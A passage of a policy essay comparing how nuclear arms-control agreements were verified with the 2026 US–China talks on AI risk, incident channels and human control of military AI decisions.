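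A nationalist could defend much of this. Americans elected a president who had promised to reverse climate policy, and a president may take advice from people he trusts. Five dissenters can also notice things that a consensus report leaves out. But a government that wants to know how bad a danger is learns little from advisers whose answer it already knew, and voters can't judge a policy properly if their government removes the reports that count against that policy.

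The lawsuit also shows a strength of national institutions, since American critics could go to court and won. A citizen who thinks the IPCC has chosen a biased set of authors has no court to go to and can only hope that some government will complain. But domestic law protects the procedure, not the science. The judge could find that Wright had picked his committee unlawfully, but he couldn't bring back the National Climate Assessment's 400 authors.

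### What other countries will believe

National bodies should do the testing and emergency planning, since an international panel lacks the access and authority. A large, rich country can also review published research about as well as a panel could, if its government lets its scientists work, but it may be harder to get people in other countries to believe the result.

In September 2025 CAISI reported that software agents running on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. Even if the tests were sound, a Chinese official, or an Indian one choosing between suppliers, would then have had good reason not to take the result on trust.

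DeepSeek's models are free to download, so other laboratories could repeat the tests. Scientists have usually persuaded other countries through this kind of independent checking. British researchers in Antarctica reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and the world believed them partly because American satellite data confirmed it. This doesn't work for the most advanced American models, whose developers give access to only a few testers, or for classified findings. Access to secrets makes a national body well informed, but other countries find it hard to believe conclusions they can't check.

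States without experts face a different problem, because they have no say in other countries' assessments. Malawi's government can download RAND's assessment for free, but RAND wrote it for FEMA, and its advice concerns American agencies. Malawi had no chance to nominate an author, comment on a draft or ask how a failed harvest in North America would affect the price of its maize. It can do all three at the IPCC because it is a member.

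A rich state can choose to do some of this work for others, as Britain does with the International AI Safety Report. It then has to invite foreign experts and let other governments comment, which makes the result close to an international panel with one sponsor. This may work well for years, but the next British government could quickly end it, and the countries that relied on it would have no vote on the decision.

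## What have agreements between two or a few states achieved?

Agreements between Washington and Moscow greatly reduced the number of nuclear weapons while both governments wanted reductions, but the last treaty limiting the two arsenals expired in February 2026. The United States and China agreed that year to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, though neither has published a way to check what the other does. The small groups of states that work on AI deal mostly with chips, trade and access to technology.

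### Missiles, warheads and uranium

The nuclear agreements have the strongest record of any bilateral framework because people can count the results.

| Agreement | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles | The United States left in 2019 |
| Uranium purchase, 1993 | Dilution of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium | Russia finished the work in 2013 |
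| New START, 2010 | A limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | It expired in February 2026 |

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries finished destroying theirs in 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. But these missiles were a small part of the two arsenals, and each side could remove and keep the warheads.

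New START also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Its limit of 1,550 warheads is a little misleading, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The treaty didn't cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons.

The uranium deal gets less attention, but its effect is the hardest to undo. Russia diluted uranium from dismantled weapons until it was useless for bombs, and the United States bought it as reactor fuel. For much of two decades, this fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Officials describe the 500 tonnes of weapons uranium as 20,000 warheads' worth, which assumes 25 kilograms per warhead. Both countries benefited from continuing the deal, which probably helped it last through their disputes over Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia.

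The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Treaties account for only part of this decline. In 1991 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War also made large arsenals seem pointless to many people in both countries.

### How the limits ended

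From 2014 the US government accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania violated the treaty. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019. His officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

New START broke down more slowly. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never restarted, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

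No negotiations on a replacement had begun by November. In May, China and Russia jointly condemned Trump's planned missile shield and called American nuclear policy "irresponsible", according to The News International's *Russia, China in warning over return to law of the jungle*. Six months later, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration of four short points, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

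Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated the sentence in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to what governments will do next.

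The leaders gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses to negotiate three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller, at roughly 600 warheads compared with around 4,000 each in the US and Russian military stockpiles. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, welcomed the statement on nuclear war but said that "we need much more than rhetoric".

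### Did the science come before the politics?

Scientists helped the nuclear powers mainly by working out whether a country could cheat undetected. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to decide whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten ships could pick up explosions as small as five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors that either a bomb or an earthquake might have caused.

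The next day President Eisenhower proposed talks on a test ban, and that autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years. But the experts had data from only one contained underground explosion. American tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, and US scientists thought the same network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Soviet negotiators suspected a trick. The talks later stalled over inspections, when the United States asked for at least seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

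When the three governments banned tests above ground in 1963, they left out underground tests, the only ones they couldn't reliably detect from abroad.

Seismologists had a similar problem with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the tremor. For a magnitude m and an explosive yield of Y kilotons, the seismologist John Murphy gave these approximate formulas for the main test sites:

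- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The rock under Semipalatinsk carries vibrations better than the rock under Nevada. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would cause a tremor of about magnitude 6.08. Someone using the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had cheated. American officials corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small, and the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of probable violations.

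In 1986, in an unofficial project agreed between the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, American seismologists set up instruments near Semipalatinsk. The project showed that the Soviet Union would allow foreign monitors near its most secret sites, which American sceptics had doubted.

The two governments then ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk that September. They compared tremors recorded at a distance with readings from a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable at a speed that depends on the yield, so both sides could use the readings to check their formulas for estimating yield from tremors. In 1990 they agreed new rules for checking the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty came into force 16 years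 after it was signed.

Scientists also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. During the 1960s, American participants argued that missile defences would only encourage each side to build more missiles. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders made it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists some credit for the treaty. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear an expensive race against better American technology, so it is hard to say how much the meetings mattered.

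In most of these cases, leaders wanted an agreement before they had the evidence to support it. The evidence then determined what they could safely sign. The INF Treaty needed very little research, because inspectors could count missiles.

The record gives some support to the nationalist view that rivals don't need an international panel. Washington and Moscow reached agreements without ever commissioning a joint estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill. But each government already accepted that the other's weapons could destroy its country, and governments don't yet agree to the same extent about the danger from AI.

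### American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, and did not hold a second round before he left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, the meeting made dialogue on AI more pragmatic. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, predicted that further meetings would limit risks without settling the underlying rivalry.

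At a summit in Washington that September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they had created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and had agreed to use Trump's term in place of "AI". But China's statement, reported by The Express Tribune, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Al Bayan's Arabic report *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, which falls short of agreeing to use it.

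The leaders also seemed to want different things from the dialogue. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development should always be under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress and that he and Xi hadn't spent long on the subject.

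Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government said what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the cold war hotline between Washington and Moscow, which gave leaders a quick way to reach each other. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

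On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

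### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met separately in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the meeting with Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

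The broader promise would require human involvement every time a drone chose its own target, while the narrower one would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. "Involved" could also mean anything from exercising careful judgement to pressing a button when a computer recommends it. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

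The understanding didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, so the public has only Bessent's account. Xinhua's report of what Xi told Trump is vaguer. In the version carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning military operations.

Neither government has published any means of checking compliance, and this promise would be harder to check than the INF Treaty. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph their launchers, but nobody outside an army can easily see whether an officer considered a target for ten minutes or approved it in a second. The two governments could at least exchange written rules on which decisions must involve a person, or let each other observe exercises.

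Testing models looks more promising, and could follow the example of the 1988 experiment. American and Chinese government scientists could each test the same model, exchange their methods and find out why their results differ. They could start with Chinese models that anyone can download, since neither side would have to reveal a secret. Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met unofficially since 2023. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed limits on AI systems that copy themselves or help people build weapons, but the two governments have not adopted those limits.

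Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Why a government that rejects the UN accepts these talks

On the same trip to Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration had already rejected UN governance of AI, so it may seem odd that he would discuss its risks with China.

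The two positions are consistent if his objection is about who decides. In talks between two states, the United States can refuse anything it dislikes. No majority can outvote it, no secretariat can expand the agenda, and no independent expert can publish a finding that embarrasses it. China is also the only country close to the United States in advanced AI, so its promise matters more to Washington than promises from a hundred states that can't build such systems.

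In the Shenzhen declaration, the three leaders called for a UN that would "conform to its fundamental mission of international peace and security", which is close to the American delegate's argument against the AI panel. They also stressed state consent and said that the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, must not abuse its jurisdiction. Putin told reporters that the UN and the court were "exceeding their mandate", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

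But the talks require some concessions. A channel for AI incidents makes sense only if an incident in one country could seriously harm the other, so by agreeing to one, the Trump administration accepts that some dangers of AI are real and cross borders, and that American laws and companies can't deal with them alone. That fits badly with a 2025 remark by one of its officials, Michael Kratsios, that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation. The administration also accepts that testing models before release is a proper subject for diplomacy, though in September Trump had been reluctant to agree to new safeguards.

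The United States hasn't conceded much sovereignty, because it has made no binding promise and can stop attending meetings whenever it likes. A nationalist could consistently support this, and could fairly argue that a warning from the Chinese government about a dangerous AI model would be more useful than another report from an international advisory body.

### Small groups of states

A small-group framework, an arrangement among a few chosen states, could in theory combine the speed of a bilateral deal with the wider coverage of an open body. The groups that work on AI have different purposes.

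| Group | Members | Main purpose | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Better methods for testing advanced models | Yes, when its members test for dangerous abilities |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by summer 2026 | Secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals | Not part of its main purpose |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed its founding agreement | Cooperation on innovation | Not part of its main purpose |

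The network of AI institutes comes closest to working on catastrophic risk. Its first members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In 2025 some of the institutes jointly tested whether AI agents would leak private data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks, and compared their testing methods. This can help governments agree on what a test result means, but the network can't compel a company to provide a model. In December 2025 it changed its name, dropping the word "safety", and members now describe its work as measurement and evaluation.

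The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of technology among friendly countries. According to Tanner and colleagues, the group's first large project is a plan to track shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with Panama's ports. Pax Silica has nothing comparable on dangerous AI systems.

Even so, this group may be better placed to act on catastrophic risk than the groups that discuss it. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Taiwan separately endorsed the group's principles. Their companies are among the few that could restrict the supply of advanced chips, though the group has so far focused on increasing that supply.

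China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and China plans to put its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to share AI technology, which many poorer governments asked for at the UN. The organisation is too new to have a record, and it could take up safety later.

The G7 group of rich democracies shows how quickly such efforts can lose attention. It agreed on a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023, later added a system for companies to report what they were doing, and updated that system in May 2026. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents at their summit a month later, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' published texts didn't mention the earlier process.

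### Leaders, outsiders and missing evidence

Agreements between two states depend heavily on the people in charge. The INF Treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice, and the American departure was enough to end it, whereas a scientific panel can lose a large member and continue, as the IPCC has done. The AI talks are weaker than the INF Treaty was, because Trump and Xi could end them without notice. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will have no legal duty to continue them.

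Personal diplomacy can also overcome resistance from officials. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles despite objections from officials in both capitals, and a working group would probably never have proposed it. China's foreign ministry similarly calls diplomacy between leaders "irreplaceable" in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). But such agreements are hard to sustain once the leaders lose interest or fall out.

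Countries outside these agreements have no say in them. Smaller Asian and Pacific states worried that, in Shenzhen, the three powers would overlook their interests, according to Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum*. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said of the Shenzhen declaration, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Sources cited in Patrick's (2026) *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* said that Washington had cut the summit's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

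Eyal's remark is too pessimistic about nuclear arms control. West Germans had no vote on the INF Treaty, but they were safer once the missiles aimed at their cities were gone. Outsiders usually gain when two powers reduce a danger they created, but have more to fear when the powers protect only themselves. For example, if an American or Chinese company released a model that helps people break into hospital computers, the two governments could warn each other without warning Kenya.

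The lack of shared evidence is probably the most serious weakness in the AI talks between the United States and China. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged figures twice a year, inspected each other's bases and used their own satellites to check for cheating, so each knew roughly what it was agreeing to. The United States and China have no shared list of AI incidents, no agreed test for a dangerous model and no outside body to judge their disagreements. Each also has a reason to hide its AI accidents, because disclosing them could embarrass its companies and reveal what its best systems can do.

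The UN's AI panel could propose a definition of a serious incident that both governments might use. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work, so it couldn't help with the Shenzhen understanding. American and Chinese officials would have to settle that question themselves or ask scientists they both trust to do it.
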